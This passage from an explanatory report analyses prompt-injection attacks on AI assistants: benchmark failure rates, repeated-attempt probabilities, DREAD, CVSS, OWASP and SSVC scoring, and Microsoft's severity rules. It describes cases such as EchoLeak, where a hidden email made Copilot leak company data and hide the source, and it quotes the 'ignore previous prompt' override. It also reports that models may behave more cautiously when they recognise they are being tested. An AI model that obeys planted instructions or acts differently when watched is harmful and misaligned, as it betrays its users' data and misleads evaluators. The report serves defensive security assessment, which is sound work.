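Models do even better on tests with known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for attacks hidden in the output of connected services, where 1 is the best possible score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. On a harder test, for search and function-calling, scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them. Yet Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 27% of scenarios against a model that scored 1.000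 on the connected-services test.

Astra did much better on the average-attempt tests, failing on 0.21% of indirect injections and 0.01% of direct ones. Most people don't use Astra, however. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on the models it was giving to paying and free ChatGPT users respectively. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the card's injection results in 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%, so they failed on 2.87% and 4.20%. If the tests are the same as Astra's, free users had a model that failed 20 times as often as Astra, the company's best.

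OpenAI cautions that, in a different set of tests on whether models respect restrictions, more capable models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. A model that is cautious during a test may be less careful with a real mailbox, in which case all of these failure rates are too low.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, allows some comparison between developers. It takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds hostile content based on attacks the company has seen in the real world. The attacks are meant to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to systems. The results here cover a selection of the benchmark's 22 models, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

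| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

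Several of the margins at the top overlap, so the order of the first four isn't certain, but they clearly differ from the bottom of the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed more often than Kimi K3, so newer models aren't always safer. PromptArmor works in AI security and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to look for attacks that work. The leaderboard's "k=5" label suggests five runs per case, but it doesn't specify whether a rate is the average over the runs or the share of cases with at least one success.

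OpenAI also tested how agents communicate by giving a model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board that already contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. The instructions reached the agent in content it read, as in the supplier's email, though OpenAI doesn't call this prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none.

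The next table sets the results for these two models side by side.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injection | Average single attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Average single attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's competition attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Five runs per case | 33.3% | 7.6% |
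| OpenAI's message board | Share of runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% | 0% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time in one test and 52% in another, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully report very different rates. The 52% comes from a message board test that OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised to provoke such failures, so it is no better an estimate of everyday risk than 0.05%. Astra improved on every test, which is stronger evidence of progress than any single figure.

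Tests can also differ in how they define success. Chu reports that a method called MINJA had a 98.2% success rate at planting entries in an agent's memory, but a planted entry does no harm until the agent acts on it.

### An even chance after 24 attempts

A failure rate of 2.87% sounds low, but the supplier can write more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

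1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-6 Sol, p is 0.0287. The chance of at least one success in 24 attempts is 1 − 0.9713²⁴, or 50.3%. Someone who sends one email each working day would have about an even chance of succeeding within five weeks. The same formula gives very different results for other OpenAI models.

| Model | Failure rate per attempt | At least one success in 24 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
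|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 64% | About 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 60% | About 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 50% | About 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 5% | About 330 |

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the calculation gives. Suppose 100 companies have assistants that receive the supplier's email. In three of them, the set-up makes the assistant follow the planted sentence every time, and in the other 97 it never does. The average success rate is 3%, and independent attempts at that rate would give a 52% chance of at least one success in 24 tries. But a supplier who picks one company at random and writes to it 24 times still has only a 3% chance, because all 24 attempts succeed or fail together.

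Real applications lie between these extremes. If a patient attacker learns nothing between attempts and each application has its own fixed success rate, variation between applications can only lower the chance of breaking into one picked at random, so that chance is at most 50%.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times over*, warns that a larger collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. A developer learns little more from ten thousand variations on an idea than from the first, and a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. Collecting more of them may even do harm. Zorz reports a case in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

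An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI's automated attacker could see the target's responses and, in the Vendy test, which tools the simulated agent called. The supplier can't see the manager's summary, so he doesn't know whether his sentence failed or how close it came. He could find out by trying it on his own copy of the assistant. This feedback is a form of access, and having it may matter more to exploitability than writing well.

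The tests above show how far off the formula can be. From OpenAI's rates for single indirect attempts, it predicts a 44% chance of success within 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% on Astra, while Gray Swan estimated 27.0% and 8.5%. The two organisations used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming that attempts are independent. Still, a single-attempt rate from a system card isn't a sound basis for calculating the risk to a particular application.

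### Strong models, weak models and whole applications

The "high" exploitability rating is clearly right for the weakest models in PromptArmor's table. An attack works on Grok 4.5 nine times in ten, so the attacker rarely needs to repeat it. Developers may still choose a weaker model because it costs less or because they want to run it on their own computers, and an attacker sending a malicious email needs no extra effort to take advantage of that choice.

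Against the strongest models, the rating depends on which part of exploitability the rater considers. The access and cost of an attempt haven't changed, because an attacker can email an assistant built on Astra just as easily as one built on GPT-5.1. But success now takes much more skill. An unskilled person's first attempt will very probably fail, and a serious attacker needs practice, automation or many targets. That is closer to medium on the scale of Meier and colleagues, where medium means an attack takes a skilled programmer. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a newer generation on 17 November, only ten weeks after Astra's card, so any rating tied to a particular model will date quickly.

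An attack success rate low enough to pose little risk to a single user can still produce many successful attacks across a large user base. If a million agents read a planted web page and each has a 0.21% chance of following its instructions, the expected number that do so is 2,100. The actual number could be close to zero or many times higher because they all read the same text, but the attacker only has to publish one page. A manager might reasonably accept that risk for her own mailbox, but a company that supplies the assistant to a million managers has to expect some attacks to succeed.

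A whole application can be easier or harder to attack than its model. In the second quarter of 2026, a review called the AI Risk Quadrant scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do and what defences they had. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer scored worst, because they read untrusted material and have wide access. The reviewers placed 11% of the agents in a category with many ways in and strong defences. A Tech Times headline misreported that figure as the share of agents that survive a single hostile document.

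The review's approach is still useful because it covers parts of the application that a test of the model leaves out. If a mailbox accepts only internal mail, exploitability stays low even with a weak model. If the assistant reads every message from the public, and anyone can buy a copy to practise on, exploitability is higher than one would expect from the model's failure rate. The manager probably doesn't know which model the assistant uses, and the software supplier may switch to a cheaper one without telling her.

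## What scores do the standard rating systems give, and do they agree?

Labels such as "high" and "medium" do little to rank threats when most get the same label, as happened with Tete's damage ratings. Scoring systems turn a rater's judgements into a number that a team can use to sort its threats. The number still depends on those judgements, and the formulas weight them very differently.

### DREAD: the mean of five scores

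In the numerical version of DREAD, a rater gives each factor from 1 to 10 and takes the mean:

DREAD = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) ÷ 5

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, use this version to rate attacks on language models. They class scores below 4 as low, from 4 to below 7 as medium, and 7 or above as high. One of the attacks is "ignore previous prompt", the best-known direct injection, in which the user tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. They give it 8 for damage, 9 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 7 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. The average is 7.6, which is high.

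Damage makes up only a fifth of the total, so an easy, widespread attack that does almost no harm can outrank a harder, narrower one that does the worst possible damage. An attack with 1 for damage and 9 for everything else scores 7.4, which is high, while an attack with 10 for damage and 3 for everything else scores 4.4, which is medium.

### CVSS 3.1: exploitability plus impact

CVSS comes from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Raters answer a fixed set of questions about a flaw, each with two to four possible answers, and every answer has a preset numerical weight. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but the studies below all use version 3.1 because it was still more common when they were written.

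| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.22 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does success need special conditions, such as a certain timing or configuration? | No (low) 0.77, yes (high) 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
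| UI, user interaction | Must someone other than the attacker do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| C, I and A | How badly does the attack affect confidentiality, integrity and availability? | For each one: none 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

The first four answers give the exploitability, and the last three give the impact:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

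The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The bands are the same as for DREAD, except that a score of 9 or more is "critical". An eighth question, about scope, is whether the attack affects anything beyond the component that has the flaw. If it does, the impact formula changes slightly and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

CVSS gives more weight to harm than to ease of exploitation, because the impact subscore can reach about 5.9 and the exploitability subscore can't exceed 3.89. The exploitability metrics are multiplied together, so a single metric that makes the attack harder lowers the whole subscore. High attack complexity cuts it by 43%, and a need for user interaction cuts it by 27%.

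### Two scores worked by hand

Mansour Bahar and Wazan treat "ignore previous prompt" as a low-complexity network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction. They give it a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, or high.

In the indirect injection example, the attacker hides the instructions in a file that the application reads. The rating again has a network attack vector and no required privileges, but with high attack complexity and required user interaction. It also adds a low impact on confidentiality.

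exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.44) = 4.22

The sum is 5.84, which rounds up to 5.9, or medium. The indirect attack does more harm by this calculation, yet it scores 1.6 points lower. Many security specialists would rank the indirect attack higher, because a planted file can give an attacker access to someone else's data.

Both of the answers that lower the score are debatable. The office manager has to ask for her summary before the sentence planted in the paper supplier's email can work, which looks like user interaction. But she asks every morning, and an assistant that summarises mail as it arrives wouldn't need her to ask. The attack needs no special timing, which suggests low complexity, but the planted sentence may fail nine times in ten. CVSS has no question about how often an attack works, so a rater has to decide whether unreliability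 counts as complexity.

Integrity is a third matter of judgement. Its rating could be low because the sentence changes only one line of one summary, or higher because that line may decide the purchase. The next table scores the email under every combination of these three judgements, assuming a network attack that needs no privileges and discloses nothing.

| Complexity and interaction | Exploitability | Score if the effect on integrity is low | Score if it is high |
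|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, no interaction | 3.89 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Low complexity, interaction needed | 2.84 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| High complexity, no interaction | 2.22 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| High complexity, interaction needed | 1.62 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Careful raters who agree on all the facts could thus score the same email anywhere from 3.1 (low) to 7.5 (high).

### OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC

OWASP, which lists prompt injection among its risks for language model applications, also publishes a Risk Rating that defines risk as likelihood times impact. Four likelihood factors describe the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number. Another four describe how easy the weakness is to find and exploit, how widely it is known, and how likely the defenders are to notice an attack. Impact has a technical part and a business part, which includes lost money and damage to reputation. The rater averages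 the scores for likelihood and for impact, turns each average into low, medium or high, and looks up the combination in a grid.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree that ends in an instruction about how quickly to act, rather than a numerical score. For a company that supplies software, the four possible results are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. The questions in the tree include whether anyone has exploited the flaw yet, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether it threatens public safety.

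### Eight prompt injections under four systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied all four systems to 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model. Scoring them by hand would have taken a team of experts months, so they used three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. They averaged the three scores for each factor, rounded the result to a whole number, and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves.

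These are the results for the eight prompt injections.

| Attack | DREAD | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous prompt" (direct) | 7.6 | 7.5 | High | Immediate |
| Indirect injection through a file | 7.4 | 5.9 | High | Immediate |
| General framework for injections | 7.2 | 8.2 | High | Immediate |
| Instructions hidden in images and sounds | 7.2 | 6.9 | Critical | Immediate |
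| Universal injection (indirect, written automatically) | 8.0 | 9.3 | High | Immediate |
| Virtual injection (a backdoor with a trigger) | 7.2 | 6.9 | Critical | Immediate |
| Tampering with the chat history | 6.2 | 5.9 | Medium | Defer |
| Deceiving a model that judges answers | 6.2 | 6.5 | Medium | Immediate |

DREAD and CVSS both rank universal injection first and tampering with the chat history at or near the bottom. They disagree most about indirect injection through a file, which ranks third under DREAD and joint last under CVSS. DREAD does not account for the victim's part in an attack, and the study gave the direct and indirect versions the same exploitability score, 8.

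The OWASP ratings reverse the order of those two attacks. Both get the same label, but when Mansour Bahar and Wazan multiply likelihood by impact, the indirect attack scores higher, at 3.8 against 3.3. The likelihoods are equal, and the difference comes from the indirect attack's greater harm to confidentiality, privacy and finances. A team deciding which to address first would therefore get a different answer from OWASP than from CVSS, while the DREAD scores are nearly equal.

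SSVC gives all but one of the eight attacks the same rating. The exception is odd, because the study found no public code for either the chat history attack or the attack on a judging model, yet it recorded a working demonstration only for the second. "Immediate" is also a strange instruction here, because it means a supplier should produce a patch at once, and prompt injection has no general patch.

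The table's ratings for user interaction are also inconsistent. Universal injection is indirect, like the attack through a file, but the raters decided that it needs no action by the victim and has low complexity. Together with a change of scope, these ratings raise its score to 9.3. Generating the planted text automatically may well make the attack simpler for the attacker, but it doesn't affect whether a victim must open or request something. If universal injection were also rated as needing interaction, its score would fall to 8.2, which is high rather than critical.

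### How the numbers compare with Tete's labels

Damage and exploitability each average 7.5 across the eight attacks, which is high on the study's scale. Tete also rated both high for tampering. Reproducibility averages about 7.9, also high, but Tete rated it medium.

This match is weaker support than it looks because Tete judged a medical application, while the study's raters judged attack techniques with no particular application in mind. Both relied on descriptions, not tests. The reproducibility figure also fits poorly with the low success rates in later tests of the strongest models.

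The mean discoverability score is only 5.6, which is medium. That seems low for a weakness so well known among developers of these applications. A team that assumes attackers will find any weakness could score discoverability as 10 throughout, which would raise the average DREAD score for the eight from 7.1 to 8.0 without any change in the attacks.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan also write that prompt injections are harder to exploit and reproduce than jailbreaks, but their scores don't support this. The two groups of jailbreaks average 6.9 and 7.6 for exploitability, compared with 7.5 for prompt injection, and both are rated less reproducible than prompt injection.

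### Does low variation mean that the systems have failed?

The study's main conclusion is that the existing systems don't suit attacks on language models, because they give different attacks such similar scores. Damage scores varied by less than 10% of their mean in five of the seven attack types. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had "network" as their attack vector. In SSVC, 53 got the same rating for exploitation, because each had a published demonstration but no known use by real attackers.

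The criticism is right that a factor with the same value for every attack doesn't help rank them. But that value may still be correct, since nearly all these attacks do arrive over a network, and changing it just to spread out the scores would make the system worse. The factor also remains useful for comparing prompt injection with a flaw that requires someone to plug in a device.

CVSS scores for prompt injection range from medium to critical. The study reports that reproducibility also varies, by 21%, but the variation in its printed scores is about 15%.

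Some of the similarity between scores may also come from the raters. GPT-4o at first gave two different jailbreaks identical OWASP scores, and Llama gave three jailbreaks identical DREAD scores. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for distinct evaluations, it changed a few numbers by a point, so the request directly affected the variation they were measuring. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding to whole numbers also tends to reduce differences. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the low variation comes from the scoring systems and how much from the method.

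Several of the models' errors came from misunderstanding the questions. GPT-4o took discoverability to mean how much researchers already knew about an attack. Llama marked user interaction as required because the attacker had to interact with the system, but the question is about people other than the attacker. The researchers corrected these errors by explaining the factor or asking a leading question, and the models revised their answers. This probably made the scores more accurate, but it means the three raters weren't independent of the two people reviewing them.

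To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine older software flaws that already had official ratings. Seven of the nine sets of CVSS answers matched the official ones exactly. But the official answers had been public for years, so the models may have learned them in training. In one of the two mismatches, the models answered that an attacker needs no privileges, while the official answer was high privileges. That difference alone raises the flaw's score from 7.2 to 9.8.

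The paper's CVSS formula for an unchanged scope mistakenly includes a factor of 1.08, which applies only when the scope changes. All eight of its CVSS scores for prompt injection are still correct, but two jailbreaks listed at 7.2 should be 5.8.

The study's suggestions for a better system are sensible even if one doubts its statistics. They include finer levels of complexity, some way to include success rates, and measures of harm that cover misinformation, biased output and loss of trust. These measures would give a slanted summary its own category, which neither DREAD nor CVSS has.

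### Prompt injection in a hospital assistant

An alternative is to score a whole route into one particular system. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) did this in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can draw on health records. They drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. For each step, they found a similar known software flaw and used its published CVSS answers.

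Three rules combine the exploitability ratings of an attack's steps. If any one of several steps will do, the combined rating is the highest of theirs, because the attacker takes the easiest step. If all the steps are necessary, or if one must follow another, the combined rating is the lowest of theirs.

For prompt injection, the attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model. The tree offers five ways to do so:

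| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Infecting a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Taking over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepting the connection | 2.22 |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 |

The easiest option scores 3.89 for exploitability. The attacker then has to inject the instructions, directly or indirectly, and both methods also score 3.89. The combined exploitability is the lower of the two steps' scores, so it is also 3.89, the highest CVSS allows. Nagaraja and Bahsi count altered medical guidance as a high impact on integrity alone, which adds 3.60 and brings the total to 7.5 after rounding.

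The total matches the score for "ignore previous prompt" but applies to a different situation. Most of the five entry routes involve breaking into something, as in the medical experiments where the attacker controlled the patient's messages. None involves a stranger sending a message that the assistant will read. For the paper supplier, the first step isn't needed, but the score stays at 3.89 because the second step is already at the maximum.

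The maximum score comes partly from how Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the injection's complexity. They rate it as low because four of the five ways in have low complexity, and they reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier. The score doesn't account for how well the model resists planted text. Before any defences are added, an assistant built on GPT-6 Astra would get the same score as one built on Grok 4.5, even though PromptArmor's attacks succeeded about twelve times as often against Grok.

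Taking the lower of two scores also gives a route with two easy steps the same score as a route with one, although the attacker has two chances to fail. The rule therefore probably overstates how easy long routes are. Multiplying the steps' scores wouldn't be right either, because CVSS exploitability isn't a probability.

Nagaraja and Bahsi repeated the exercise for two other goals, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Of the 15 routes they scored across all three goals, 13 scored 7.5, including prompt injection under each goal. CVSS gives confidentiality, integrity and availability the same weights, so a changed treatment, a leaked record and an unavailable record get the same score. An optional part of CVSS lets an organisation specify which of these matters most to it, but none of the scores discussed here use it.

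Nagaraja and Bahsi proposed attack trees in response to the earlier complaint about low variation, but their own starting scores vary even less than those of Mansour Bahar and Wazan. They explain that the scores were bound to be high because they chose serious goals and systems that anyone can reach over a network, with no defences. They say the scores are for ranking and comparison, and that equal scores don't mean equal risks. The tree shows an engineer where two attack routes differ, and the scores spread out once the engineer adds defences to it.

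That is a fair account of what their scores can show. It also means that the 7.5 is close to an assumption, because any attack gets that score if the rater judges that it comes over the network, faces no obstacles and does serious harm of one kind.

### When the scenario changes, so does the score

Moia and colleagues scored a general list of threats, then scored threats again in particular applications. In the general list, an indirect prompt that makes an application run the attacker's code gets 8.3. The same threat gets 7.1 in two of their scenarios, a cloud application that solves problems by running code and an agent that reads email. They say they adapted the scores to each scenario but don't say which answers they changed.

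In another example, an attacker who poses as a legitimate user can give the model instructions in that person's name. The harm is much the same wherever the model runs, but the scores differ. The attack scores 6.4 when the model runs on a server, because the attacker can do this from anywhere, and 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, because the attacker needs either the device itself or malicious software on it.

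A score for prompt injection is therefore incomplete without a specified application. Still, the three studies give very similar scores for direct injection.

| Study | Direct: exploitability | Direct: total | Indirect: exploitability | Indirect: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour Bahar and Wazan | 3.9 | 7.5 | 1.6 (through a file) | 5.9 |
| Moia and colleagues | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 for altered behaviour, 8.3 for running code |
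| Nagaraja and Bahsi | 3.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

The total scores for direct injection are similar, but the studies reach them differently. Moia and colleagues assume that the attacker needs an ordinary user's access, which lowers exploitability by a full point, but they also add small effects on confidentiality and availability, which raise the impact by about as much. For indirect injection, the totals themselves differ. Two of the studies treat the need for the victim's participation and for special conditions as making the attack harder, and the third counts neither.

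Moia and colleagues also compared OWASP's ratings with the CVSS scores, leaving out the business factors. The OWASP ratings were usually higher, and six threats were rated critical under OWASP but none under CVSS. For example, theft of users' data had a low CVSS score of 3.1 but a high OWASP rating.

One awkward property of the OWASP grid is that it can rate a threat above another whose likelihood and impact scores have a higher product. In their results, the theft of users' data scored 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, which multiply to about 24. A threat that stops a model from using some of its abilities scored 5.8 for both, which multiply to about 33. Yet the data theft is rated high and the other threat medium, because 6.5 is just above the line for a high likelihood and 5.8 is just below it.

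Averaging also understates a harm that falls mainly on one property. For direct instructions that manipulate a model, Moia and colleagues scored the loss of integrity at 9, the maximum, and the losses of confidentiality, availability and accountability at 2, 1 and 1. The average is 3.3, near the bottom of the medium band. Under CVSS, a high impact on integrity alone gives well over half of the maximum impact score, so CVSS better reflects the damage from an attack whose main effect is an altered answer.

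The scores, Moia and colleagues warn, are "references rather than exact measurements", since another rater could interpret the same threat differently.

### Is DREAD too subjective to use?

Microsoft replaced DREAD with its bug bar. The usual complaint about DREAD is that its scores depend too much on who assigns them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan agree, and add that DREAD ignores the setting and the business at risk and makes no allowance for defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS over DREAD because DREAD scores follow no common standard and rarely refer to catalogued flaws, which makes them hard to compare with anyone else's.

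The three language models rated the damage from one image-based jailbreak as 5, 6 and 8. All three interpreted the damage factor correctly, but two based their scores on the attack's need for particular circumstances, while the third based its score on the cases where the attack would do serious harm. DREAD doesn't specify which approach is right, so the researchers averaged the scores.

CVSS gives raters fewer choices than DREAD. They can't give damage a 6, but they can still disagree about whether an effect is low or high, and the formula can turn one such disagreement into a large difference in score. Changing integrity from low to high adds 2.2 to the CVSS score of the supplier's email, whereas moving one DREAD factor by three points changes the total by only 0.6. A clear advantage of CVSS is that a score normally comes with the answers behind it, so a reader who disagrees with one can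 change it and recalculate. Readers can do this with a DREAD score only if the rater has published all five numbers and the reasons for them.

Microsoft didn't drop DREAD completely either. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite a Microsoft page dated August 2023, on threat modelling for drivers, that still describes DREAD and its scale from 1 to 10.

DREAD's defenders can reply that a team with forty threats and time to deal with ten needs only a rough order. Five quick questions will usually separate the worst threats from the trivial ones, and the team may learn more from discussing whether the damage is a 5 or an 8 than from the number itself. The results for the eight prompt injections partly support this, since DREAD and CVSS ranked the same attack as the worst. A rough order is less helpful in the middle of the ranking, where DREAD gave three of the eight a score of 7.2. It also works only if one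 group does all the rating, because a 7 from one company can't be compared with a 7 from another.

OWASP has been working on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A 2025 draft, which concentrates on agents, combines a CVSS score with a rating of the features that give an agent more freedom, such as acting without approval, using tools and remembering earlier sessions. It could therefore produce different scores for the version of the manager's assistant that places orders and the version that only writes summaries, even when both receive the same email. Scorers would still have to decide whether her request for a summary counts as user interaction, because that decision is part of the CVSS score.

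## How do vendors rate reported flaws, and when do they decline to call them vulnerabilities?

The studies in the previous section rated attacks from published descriptions. A vendor rates reports about its own products, and its rating can affect how quickly engineers work on a fix and whether the person who found the flaw earns a reward. The vendor can also decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. Microsoft is a well-documented example because it publishes its rules and researchers have reported a series of prompt injections in its Copilot assistants.

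### Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems

Microsoft lists prompt injection under "inference manipulation", a category for attacks that manipulate a model's response to an individual request without changing the model. The severity depends on what the injection lets an attacker do.

| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
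| The same, but with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the generated output | None given |

Microsoft treats these levels as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The table does not include how often an attack works.

Under these rules, the paper supplier's email has no severity if the office manager's assistant only writes summaries. If the assistant can order paper as soon as the email arrives, it could be critical, because the supplier gets a purchase made in the manager's name without her doing anything. If she has to click something first, the rating drops to important.

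For attacks that only change the output, Microsoft refers readers to a separate list of content-related issues. Microsoft decides whether each issue is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. The list includes hate speech, unfair treatment and help with chemical weapons. The closest category to the supplier's email is "information integrity", which covers false or misleading content meant to deceive people or manipulate public understanding. Showing one manager a flattering line about paper, or one doctor a wrong dose, hardly affects public understanding. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive, so its staff could still investigate either case.

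Microsoft's earlier announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, used the name "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself. An injected instruction counts as one if it makes the model perform a completely different task, but injecting irrelevant information doesn't. The supplier's sentence falls between these examples, since the assistant still summarises the mail but favours one sender.

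According to the announcement, severity would also be higher when other users see the manipulated response, or when someone uses it to make decisions that affect those users. The slanted summary fits that description, but it has no severity in the current table.

The announcement used the word "tampering" only for changes to the model itself, such as directly modifying its stored weights or corrupting its training code. The current classification no longer includes the word or the section on manipulating models during training. The supplier's email would not count as tampering under either version.

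An older Microsoft guide to sorting reports of machine learning flaws is closer to Tete's view. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it three years before prompt injection was named. They describe an attacker who stealthily modifies a query to get a desired response, and call this "a breach of model input integrity". They note that this doesn't necessarily result in an access violation or an elevation of privilege, so an attack could make their list even if its only effect was a worse answer.

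### Should a slanted answer have a severity?

Tete rates the damage from altered output as "high" while Microsoft's table lists no severity, largely because the two ratings have different purposes. Tete was rating a single application for doctors. Microsoft has to sort reports about products that people use for almost anything, so it often can't know whether a slanted answer will concern paper or medicine.

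Vendors also have practical reasons to leave out output manipulation. Models give wrong answers without any attacker, so an investigator may struggle to show that planted text caused a particular error. It is much easier to establish whether an attacker obtained another user's email. Engineers can also block a route by which data leaves a product, but they have no comparable way to guarantee a fair summary.

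A vendor might want a narrow definition for these reasons, but they don't show that the harm is small. The medical experiments described earlier changed models' advice about dangerous drugs without stealing anything. A hospital that copied Microsoft's table into its own threat model would have no severity rating for that attack and would have to rate the damage itself.

A July 2026 case shows how hard it can be to separate output from data. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot quietly alter a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, which then affected the next document that used it. Two Microsoft fixes had not closed the underlying flaw.

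The attack Constantin describes puts wrong numbers in a report that someone may rely on, but it steals no data. Because the altered text is saved to a file, the result is tampering even in the narrow sense. The attack also spreads without further work by the attacker, so a rater who considered only the first altered report would underestimate the number of people affected.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-known prompt injection with an official score. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office applications. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

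The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot processed the email, it could follow those instructions, collect sensitive information from the company's internal data and send it to the attacker. It also concealed the source of the instructions, so the user couldn't trace what had happened.

According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the model's context. This included the whole chat history, details such as user and organisation names, and whatever Copilot had retrieved through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects it to a company's mail and files. Copilot gives employees only data they are already allowed to see, but according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, that can include sensitive material. Aim Security thinks most organisations using Copilot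 were probably at risk because Copilot's default settings allowed the attack. A company could have reduced the risk by configuring Copilot to ignore external email.

Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected, and Aim Security repeats this. The CVE entry, as reproduced in the public database GCVE (2025), includes an assessment dated 14 June 2025 by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA recorded no exploitation, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists one public demonstration of the attack on GitHub.

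Aim Security contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the very high side to fix a flaw like this. It took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything.

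### Why EchoLeak has two CVSS scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE lists both ratings.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
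| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

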